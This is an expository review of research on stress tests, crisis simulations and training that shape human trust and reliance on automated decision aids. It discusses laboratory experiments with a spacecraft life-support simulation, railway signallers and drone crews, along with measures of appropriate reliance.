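# Stress tests and crisis simulations of AI-assisted decisions: what they reveal and whether they calibrate human trust

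## What stress tests, crisis exercises and calibrated trust are

A stress test puts a system under severe conditions chosen to show where it fails. Airlines, hospitals, banks and armed forces all depend on automated decision systems, meaning software that acts on its own or recommends an action to a person, and they have good reason to stress-test it before they rely on it. A sandbox, which is a test environment separate from real operations, suits this because errors there do no harm. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets firms try a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. In a crisis exercise, people such as pilots, doctors, soldiers or officials make decisions in a simulated emergency, with or without the real system. The organisers want to prepare these people as well as learn about the equipment.

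People use "simulation" for both machine-only trials and rehearsals with a crew, so evidence about the machine is easily mistaken for evidence about the crew. Ten thousand simulated runs of a ship's navigation system can establish how often it fails and under what conditions, but not whether the officer on the bridge will notice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, describes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A test of the machine alone might have revealed the malfunction, but only a trial that included a crew could have revealed their failure to intervene.

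How much weight a simulation deserves depends on whether it finds faults, whether behaviour in it predicts behaviour in a real crisis, and whether taking part improves calibration, so that people afterwards rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

These questions call for different evidence, so a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. Evidence about faults comes from comparing what testers found with what later went wrong in service, which makes a clean test result hard to interpret when it first comes in. Evidence about behaviour comes from comparing the exercise with a record of a real emergency, and real emergencies are rare. This comparison depends heavily on fidelity, i.e. how closely the simulation reproduces the equipment, information and stress of the real task. People in an exercise know that nobody will die, and they generally suspect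 that something is about to go wrong. For calibration, an observer has to watch the same people use the system before and after, on cases where the observer knows the right answer. The observer must then look for transfer, meaning whether people apply what they learned in training to real work or new situations. Laboratory experiments often provide data of this kind, though with lower stakes, while accident reports rarely do.

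### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether a person accepts a system's output, checks it or overrides it. Lee and See base this distinction on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice. A questionnaire about trust at the end of a drill is therefore weak evidence of what the same people will do in the next emergency.

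The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they trace most often to false alarms that occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the normal hours. In 1,000 hours the crew will hear about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will also ignore it when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley use "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse. A crew's poor performance in an exercise may thus be evidence of mistakes by the people who designed the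 job.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Trust above that level is overtrust, which Lee and See link to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which they link to disuse. If a navigation system is nearly always right in open water but often wrong near the coast, a captain whose trust matches its average reliability over the voyage will trust it too little in open water and too much near the coast. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Researchers who study AI advice more often use the term "discrimination" for the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, case by case.

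### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation.

Experimenters can measure both kinds of error by staging failures. For omission errors, they introduce a real problem, such as an engine fault, without triggering the alert, and record the share of participants who miss it. For commission errors, they have the aid recommend the wrong action while the instruments still show the right one, and record the share who follow the aid. People also miss problems and choose wrongly without an aid, so both results need to be compared with those of an unaided group. If 30% of aided participants overlook a fault that 10% of unaided participants overlook,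 the aid accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its known failures warrant. Measuring it requires a record of the operator's checks, such as how often they open the raw data, and a standard for how much checking those failures warrant.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely known review, concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These conclusions may not extend to exercises in which instructors plant failures, because in ordinary practice the system nearly always works. Experimenters have tested planted failures separately.

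### Why matched averages are not enough

An aid gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Anna accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Ben cannot tell which answers are wrong and rejects 10 at random, so on average he accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Both accept 90 answers, and both might report that they trust the aid about 90%, which matches its reliability.

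Now suppose that each case is a yes-or-no question, so rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer. Anna gets 100 answers right. Ben gets 82 right, 81 by accepting correct advice and one by happening to reject wrong advice. Accepting all the advice without looking at the evidence would have given 90 right answers. Ben's supervision therefore makes the outcome worse than no supervision, even though his acceptance rate exactly matches the advice's accuracy.

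Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the difference between Anna and Ben into a measurement. They define the reliance level only over cases in which the person's own answer differs from the aid's, because in the remaining cases nobody can tell whom the person followed. The reliance level is the share of those conflicts in which the person goes with the aid. They then compare three scores:

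- R is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could expect from the information available.
- M is the best score that the same ideal decision-maker could expect while following the aid exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the score of the real person.

The gap R − M is reliance loss, the points lost by following the aid too often or too seldom. The gap M − B is discrimination loss, the points lost by following it in the wrong cases. To put different experiments on one scale, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that an ideal combination of person and aid could gain over the better of the two alone. If we apply these measures loosely to the example, Ben's reliance loss is zero, and his whole shortfall of 18 answers is discrimination loss. Measuring in points also gives little weight to choices that barely affect the result. If the person and the aid are equally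 uninformed, it makes no difference whom the person follows, but the percentage of acceptances alone wouldn't show that.

Real users are much closer to Ben than to Anna. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI's advice conflicted with the person's first answer in about a third of cases. In those conflicts, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% is weak evidence of sound judgement, because people mostly kept their first answer even when the advice was right.

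By the same averages, opposing advice was right in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrong in about 13. People ended up right in roughly half of these conflicts, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always taken the advice. Berger and colleagues fit a model that separates two causes, a general reluctance to take advice and an inability to tell good advice from bad, and they find both. Training that only encouraged people to trust the AI would address the reluctance but wouldn't help them tell good advice from bad.

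### How often checking pays

Checking whether an output is right takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the system is nearly always right. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and an unnoticed error wastes 500. If the chance of an error is *p*, skipping the check loses 500*p* minutes on average, so checking saves time only when *p* exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, checking all 1,000 outputs takes 1,000 minutes and saves 500.

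A drill can teach an operator of that system the wrong failure rate. The instructors run 10 scenarios and make the system fail in 2 of them. This is reasonable, because at the true rate they would need about 1,000 scenarios to show a single failure. But a trainee who believes the 20% rate expects to lose an average of 100 minutes on each unchecked output and will check everything. On the job, that wastes 500 minutes in every 1,000 uses. Alternatively, the trainee may go weeks without seeing a failure, decide that the drill was unrealistic, and stop checking altogether.

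The exercise may still have taught people what a failure looks like, which can be more useful. Suppose the system fails only in bad weather, and 20 of the 1,000 uses are in bad weather. The chance of error is then 1 in 20 in bad weather, which is 25 times the threshold, and zero the rest of the time. An operator who has learned to recognise the conditions spends 20 minutes checking those 20 outputs and saves 500 minutes. The operator is using the same skill as Anna, but before looking at the evidence, to decide where to look.

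The threshold moves with the stakes, too. If an unnoticed error costs 5,000 minutes instead of 500, it drops to 0.02%, and checking every output of the same system pays handsomely. So an unchecked output may be sensible economy in a billing office and complacency in an operating theatre. (The sum assumes that a check always catches the error. A less reliable check raises the threshold.)

### What a better measure would record

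Much of the research on calibration does not record enough to distinguish Anna from Ben. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions, even though the two ideas are distinct. In a typical experiment, researchers make the AI more or less trustworthy and see whether people follow it more or less.

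*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance objectively. It excluded several others that reported only accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI, or how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Even among the 22, eight reported the rate of agreement and eight the rate of changed answers. Neither rate shows whether people followed the AI in the right cases.

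Asking people about their trust does not solve the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each one, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, which suggests that the questions measured nearly the same thing. The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but this finding is weaker than the one about the ratings. Participants were not told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, and the statistical models meant to track calibration over time did not give reliable estimates.

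A more informative record includes, for each case, the person's answer before any advice, the advice, and the final answer, with each marked right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis set out all the combinations. The useful ones are those in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

| Person's first answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
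| Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Turned down good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held out against bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave in to bad advice |

These rows give two separate rates, the share of good advice taken and the share of bad advice resisted. The 34% and 80% in the pooled datasets are rates of this kind. By contrast, an older scoring method counts it as appropriate reliance when the person and the aid both start out right and the person keeps their answer, even though the person may have ignored the aid completely.

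Even a complete count of right and wrong answers can miss a change in how people judge. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was 70% accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes than those working alone. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, needed about as much evidence as those working alone.

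Benk and Miller detect this with signal detection theory, which splits performance into sensitivity and a criterion. Let *H* be the share of real themes a person finds and *F* the share of absent themes the person wrongly reports, and let *Z* convert each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from absent ones, is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*). The criterion, the amount of evidence the person demands before reporting a theme, is *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]. Someone with a lower criterion finds more real themes but also reports more absent ones, so their accuracy may barely change. A forensic analyst with a lower criterion for matching suspects to files would miss fewer culprits but make more false accusations. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

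To find out whether an exercise had improved calibration, an organisation would plant errors of known kinds at a known rate. It would log first answers, advice, final answers and checks, weight each mistake by its consequences, and repeat the measurement some weeks later on new cases. However, Ventura and colleagues note from earlier work that making people commit to a judgement before they see the advice reduces over-reliance, so recording first answers may make participants seem less over-reliant than they normally are. Participants could instead work through all the cases alone and then again with the aid, but that doubles the time and gives them a second look at every case. Neither method is feasible in an emergency that unfolds in seconds, where a separate group working without the aid is probably the best comparison available.

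Benk and Sokol raise a further objection that better record-keeping cannot answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was correct and the hiker was right to trust it, but this doesn't show whether the decision was good. Trust can be calibrated only if someone can establish what the right output was and the goals and options stay fixed. Benk and Sokol think the framework of Guo and colleagues works well only when the decision problem is already settled in this way.

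Emergencies commonly raise both questions that have an answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and questions that may have none even years later, such as whether officials should have evacuated a city because of a forecast. For the second kind, Benk and Sokol would judge the decision process by how well people worked out their goals and alternatives, and by whether handing the choice to a machine was a sensible strategy. They concede that this is difficult, because few people will call a decision successful if it led to harm such as a head injury.

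## Training operators on a decision aid that fails

An instructor can tell trainees that an automated aid sometimes fails, or can let it fail while they practise with it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gave a pessimistic assessment of both instructions and simple practice, but practice with an aid that nearly always works gives people little reason to check it. Between 2008 and 2016, researchers ran several laboratory experiments in which some people saw the aid fail and others only heard that it might. These experiments, most of them from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, are the most direct test of whether experiencing a failure changes how people use an aid afterwards.

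### A simulated life-support system

Participants in the Berlin experiments supervise a spacecraft's life-support system in a computer simulation called AutoCAMS. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and proposes a repair. If the diagnosis is right and the participant sends the repair order, the fault disappears after 60 seconds. If the diagnosis is wrong, the fault remains, and the participant has to keep the cabin stable by hand while finding the real cause.

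The experimenters can make the aid fail by suppressing its alarm or by having it display a wrong diagnosis. When the alarm is suppressed, anyone who isn't watching the gauges makes an omission error. When the diagnosis is wrong, anyone who sends the proposed repair makes a commission error. The gauges stay accurate in both cases. For example, the aid may diagnose a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal, even though the flow meter shows that the flow is far too low.

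Each gauge stays blank until the participant clicks on it and goes blank again after 10 seconds, so the program can log which readings the participant opened and when. Clicks made when there is no alarm show how closely participants watch for faults the aid might miss, while clicks between an alarm and the repair order show how thoroughly they check the diagnosis. The researchers worked out in advance which readings, usually two to four, are needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis. This gives them the standard required to measure complacency, since they can calculate what share of the needed readings a participant opened. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, and these tasks compete for their attention.

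Many people follow a wrong diagnosis in this task even after a warning. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments. In the first, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid and another 14 worked without one. All of them had learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the experimenters had told the aided students that the aid was imperfect and to check it. While the aid was right, the students using it chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for the unaided group. When the aid then misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 aided students sent the wrong repair order, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

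The aid thus raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 36 when it was wrong. By these figures, it would do more harm than good only if more than a fifth of its diagnoses were wrong. This estimate treats all wrong repairs as equally serious and assumes that people would check no more carefully if the aid failed that often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a similar threshold from earlier research, which found that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below 70–75%. An aid can therefore be well worth using even if it leads nearly half its users into error when it fails.

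### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The Berlin group's first training experiment had 24 participants. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could fail. In the later test, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the gauges any more closely when there was no alarm. Seeing the aid misdiagnose faults had apparently not led them to suspect that it might also miss a fault entirely.

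Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) reversed the design in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* to test whether this pattern was real. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid on 10 faults, and the experimenters warned everyone that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed 2 of the 10 faults but diagnosed the rest correctly. For the others, it worked perfectly.

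The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned, and trained on missed alarms | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
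| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The difference at the first missed fault is very large, but the percentages represent only 2 of 11 people in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. With groups this small, the true rate among people trained in this way could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the exact figures are too uncertain to plan a training programme around.

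By the second missed fault, the warned group had caught up. They had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from two in training. The benefit of the training was learning this earlier, when missing a fault did no harm. On a real spacecraft, most of the warned group would have learned it by overlooking a fault in the life-support system.

The training did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis. The final row of the table is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the warned group had also experienced two missed alarms by then, so the groups' experience no longer differed much. The checks on the first nine diagnoses are a fairer comparison, because the aid had not yet failed during the test. The trained group checked them no more thoroughly than the warned group did. Three quarters of the participants also accepted the last diagnosis,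 even though the aid had missed two of the previous four faults.

Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But they had not monitored the system more closely than the others when there was no alarm, and people who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. Watching for faults the aid misses and checking its diagnoses appear to be separate habits, so instructors cannot assume that training one builds the other.

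Bahner and colleagues see something desirable in this. In Lee and See's terms, the trainees' trust was specific to each function. In training, the aid had missed two faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight, so the trainees had good reason to doubt its alarms and none to doubt its diagnoses. Their trust was well calibrated to the aid they had practised with, but the aid in the test also had a weakness that the training had not shown them.

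### A week later

These tests took place on the same day as the training with the aid, but a crew may not see a real failure until months after training. In a later experiment on a similar process-control task, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them faced both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis in a three-hour test.

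The people who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the wrong diagnosis. A different team of researchers had reproduced the Berlin result after a longer interval. An aid that misses some faults but correctly diagnoses every fault it detects may teach people to worry when there is no alarm and to believe the diagnosis when there is one. Training on one weakness could therefore make people more exposed to another, rather than merely failing to protect them from it, although the evidence doesn't establish this.

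The training had also produced differences in trust between the groups, but these disappeared during the test. Everyone was now using the same aid and seeing the same failures, so their trust should have converged if they were paying attention, and the convergence doesn't show that the training wore off within hours. A more worrying possibility is that trust also gradually rises when an aid works without a fault for years, which a three-hour test with two failures cannot settle.

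The aid's wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than its missed faults in this experiment. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found the same in a separate process-control experiment. At the first failure after a run of correct advice, wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did. A likely reason is that wrong advice gives people an answer that seems complete, so they think less about the problem than they would with no advice. If an instructor has time to stage only one kind of failure, these results favour a wrong recommendation over a missing one.

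Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every function of the aid in training. This is a sensible inference, but none of these experiments trained a group on both missed faults and wrong diagnoses and then tested it on each. The recommendation also assumes that instructors know how the aid can fail. If exposure protects people mainly against the failures they have seen, a crisis exercise will prepare a crew least for the failures that nobody thought to stage, which are also the most likely to surprise them in service.

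### How long the effect of one failure lasts

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tracked how much 88 engineering students, in four groups of 22, trusted and checked the aid after a single failure. The students had first passed a 45-minute test of their ability to manage faults without the aid, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the same experiment. They then practised briefly with the aid, which was always right during the practice, though the experimenters again warned everyone to check it.

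The aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for two of the groups, while the other two saw no early failure. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. The students expected the session to last five half-hour blocks, but it ended after one or four, so they could not guess that the end was near. Strictly speaking, this is a study of early experience on the job, because the failure came after training, but the same thing could easily happen in a drill.

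| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Taken together, the groups that had seen a failure made significantly fewer commission errors, but almost all of the difference came from the students who met the second failure soon after the first. After 20 correct diagnoses the gap was 3 people against 2, which is no evidence of protection. The researchers found no significant overall effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors they could hardly have detected a gradual loss of protection. An instructor therefore can't tell from the pooled figures whether the benefit lasts even two hours.

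The results for checking were more encouraging. In the two groups with the longer session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference persisted through all four blocks. Despite the extra checking, the more thorough group did not take significantly longer to respond to faults.

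Their trust, rated on a 10-point scale, fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next 10, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. But checking did not decline as trust returned, so measuring trust alone would have wrongly suggested that the lesson had worn off.

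The results include how often the students resisted a wrong diagnosis and how thoroughly they checked, but not how often they rejected a correct one, which is needed to judge calibration. General suspicion of the aid would also have protected them on the final fault. The high rate of checking suggests that they were looking at the evidence and not simply refusing advice, and in this task a complete check reveals the answer to anyone who understands what it shows.

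### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. According to the log, students who caught the aid's mistake slowed down noticeably when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right.

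The students who followed a wrong diagnosis might have understood the readings and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have taken the readings in. To find out, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had looked at and what they showed. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as they would have seen if the aid had been right, when the real flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

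Four people is a very small sample for a psychological effect, but the comparison with the students who caught the mistake supports it. Only 4 of those 77 failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The pace of work in the first experiment also supports the effect, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking directly at.

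A log of checks is better evidence than a questionnaire about trust, but it shows only that a trainee opened the right screen. An operator can follow the checking procedure perfectly out of habit, without taking in the reading. Warnings and procedures that simply demand more checks could make this worse, because they reward opening the screen whether or not the trainee takes in what it shows. Instructors could instead stop the simulation without notice and ask what the last reading was, as the Berlin group did. They could also have trainees write down the reading they expect before they open the gauge, so that a mismatch is harder to overlook, although these experiments did not try it.

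### What trainees learn about the failure rate

A trainee who sees an aid fail also forms an idea of how often it fails. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test, so the two rates were similar. An aid in service fails far less often, so a drill can lead trainees to expect too many failures. The experiment could not have detected this problem, because it never tested people on an aid much more reliable than the one they had trained with.

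*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how users' estimates of an aid's reliability vary with how much exposure they have had to it and how conspicuous its errors are. It also separates the sensitivity of these estimates from their calibration. Someone who estimates a 99% reliable aid at 85% and a 90% reliable one at 75% is sensitive to the difference between them but badly calibrated on both. Staged failures are usually frequent and conspicuous, so a drill changes both factors the study varies.

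Other research suggests that people already tend to underestimate how reliable an aid is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that decision-makers often do this with imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect a machine to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 people. Participants trusted and used the automation more when it was more reliable, but they still used it too little when its reliability was high. Training with a 20% failure rate could make people underestimate an aid even more.

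A very bad start may be particularly hard to undo. In another pair of experiments, people received recommendations on which colour was dominant in a display. Over 300 trials, trust declined when the recommendations' reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but increased when it rose from 70% to 100%. The task is much simpler than running a life-support system, but the result is a reason for instructors not to make an aid fail in half of the scenarios just to give trainees practice with failures.

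People can underestimate an aid and still follow it when it is wrong, because a low overall opinion of it does not help them recognise the cases in which it fails. A trainee would need to learn about specific failures, such as that the aid confuses two faults, and which reading distinguishes them.

People also learn little from experience with an aid if they do not find out when it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues had each trainee write down every fault that occurred, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Without this, a trainee who overlooked a fault the aid missed might have thought that the aid had worked perfectly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points to the same need among people taking advice from language models. Participants in its first experiment adjusted to how reliable their assistant was,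 and the results of a second suggest that feedback on the true answers was crucial to this adjustment. Without that feedback, people's ratings of how often the assistant made errors still showed some sensitivity to its quality, but their reliance did not improve with experience.

A warning is a poor substitute for such feedback. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been told about possible errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not, but the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly. Everyone in the Berlin experiments received a warning, so those experiments can measure how much exposure to failures adds to a warning but not the effect of the warning itself.

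### From students to working operators

The Berlin participants were engineering students, mostly in their early or mid-twenties, who had never used the simulation. Manzey and colleagues think such students are fairly similar to the people who operate systems of this kind, and the students did have to learn a complicated task. The researchers are more concerned that complacency and the loss of manual skill develop over months or years in a real control room, while the experiments had to produce them in a few hours. The laboratory results probably overstate how long a lesson lasts, since no student had to stay alert through a year without a failure.

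The students also knew that they were in an experiment about an aid, had few other duties, and faced no real danger. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Expecting a researcher to test them may have made the students check the aid more than engineers do at work, but earning 70 euros with no lives at stake may have made them check it less. These objections make the sizes of the effects much less certain than the finding that exposure protects mainly against the failure shown. That finding is the least vulnerable because it comes from comparing two functions of the same aid, used by the same people under the same conditions.

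Researchers studied whether laboratory findings about trust hold for experienced operators by observing 21 signallers in four British railway signalling centres. Each had at least five years' experience with a system that automatically sets routes for trains. Signallers can leave the system to work, block it from part of the track, or set a route before it does. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing. The signallers then answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

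Signallers' habits varied widely, even at similar workstations with the same timetable. They spent between 16% and 73% of their time purely monitoring, and between 1% and 19% intervening. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation when trains were running smoothly, behaved very differently on the two days. Those who intervened least reported more trust in the system. But trust did not differ significantly between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little, which fits the Berlin finding that checking can stay high after trust has recovered.

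Laboratory studies have generally found that an aid's reliability and competence matter most for trust, but among the signallers, understanding was the strongest factor. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they knew how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The results differ because experimenters deliberately vary how reliable an aid is, whereas a safety-critical system in service is highly reliable for everyone who uses it, so the differences between users must come from something else. The route-setting system also does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller has to know it well to judge when to step in.

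The evidence for this is fairly thin. After leaving out repeat observations and two sessions with serious disruption, the researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for each of three activities. With 57 comparisons among 19 people, about three would be significant by chance, and the study found nine. It also does not show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated, because nobody recorded whether each intervention improved on what the system would have done. A signaller who rarely intervened may have understood the system well enough to leave it alone, or may have mistakenly believed they understood it.

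## Warning crews about a system's limits

The Berlin group warned everyone, but other researchers have described a system's weaknesses to only some participants. A warning costs much less than staging failures in a simulator. It often changes what people think of the system, but it improves their performance much less reliably.

### A drone crew with an autonomous pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 30 teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a person in another room following a script, which allowed the researchers to stage failures whenever they wanted.

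For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the route and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera settings, and the photographer takes the picture and reports whether it is good. All the teams learned this procedure from 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, but the training came in three versions, with 10 teams in each:

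- Control training covered only the equipment, the roles and the procedure.
- Coordination training added a good example. During the practice mission, the pilot sent information or asked for it after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, and the slides encouraged people to share what their teammates needed.
- Trust calibration training added a warning. The slides described the pilot as still in development, prone to mistakes and in need of persistent messages. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher suggested sending the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

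The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. In three failures, the pilot itself went wrong. It kept asking for information it already had, set the wrong speed and altitude, or, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Four others were equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a broken message channel, which forced the team to pass information by another route. The analysis left out an eighth failure that mixed the two kinds. A team overcame a failure if it dealt with the problem and got a good photograph within a set time, usually seven minutes.

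Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the pilot. Neither prediction held.

| Measure | Effect of training | Size (partial eta squared) | Which teams differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | p = 0.036 | not given | Coordination better than control |
| Equipment failures overcome | p = 0.853 | not given | None |
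| Speed and success in photographing targets | p = 0.041 | 0.07 (see below) | Coordination better than control |
| Information volunteered per request | p = 0.016 | about 0.24, calculated from the test statistic | Coordination better than both others |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot", change from first to last mission | p = 0.005 | 0.35 | Calibration higher than both others after the last mission |
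| Longer trust questionnaire, change from first to last mission | p = 0.214 | 0.116 | None |

The effect on trust is large as measured by partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation that other factors explain. Teams with calibration training trusted the pilot about as much after the last mission as after the first, while the other teams ended with less trust. But this result comes from a single question. Answers to eight more detailed questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no such effect.

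The evidence that coordination training improves performance is weaker than it looks in the table. The 0.07 for photographing targets appears to be a misprint, since the test statistic implies about 0.007, or less than 1% of the variation. The test also seems to count every target as a separate observation, although there were only 30 teams, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The researchers had not predicted the advantage on pilot failures, and they compared coordination training only with control training on that measure. With 10 teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from calibration training.

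Still, it was the coordination teams that improved at handling the pilot's failures, not the calibration teams, whose trust held steady. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the task. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so whatever the others thought of it, they could only keep working with it or give up. A confused pilot needed accurate information, sent promptly and repeatedly. The coordination teams had practised sending information promptly, whereas the calibration teams had mainly learned that they might have to repeat themselves.

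### Instructions to verify

A warning might do more where people are free to ignore the system. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments in which students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the correct button. An automated monitor announced these events and recommended a response. The students knew the monitor was fallible and the gauges and map were always right.

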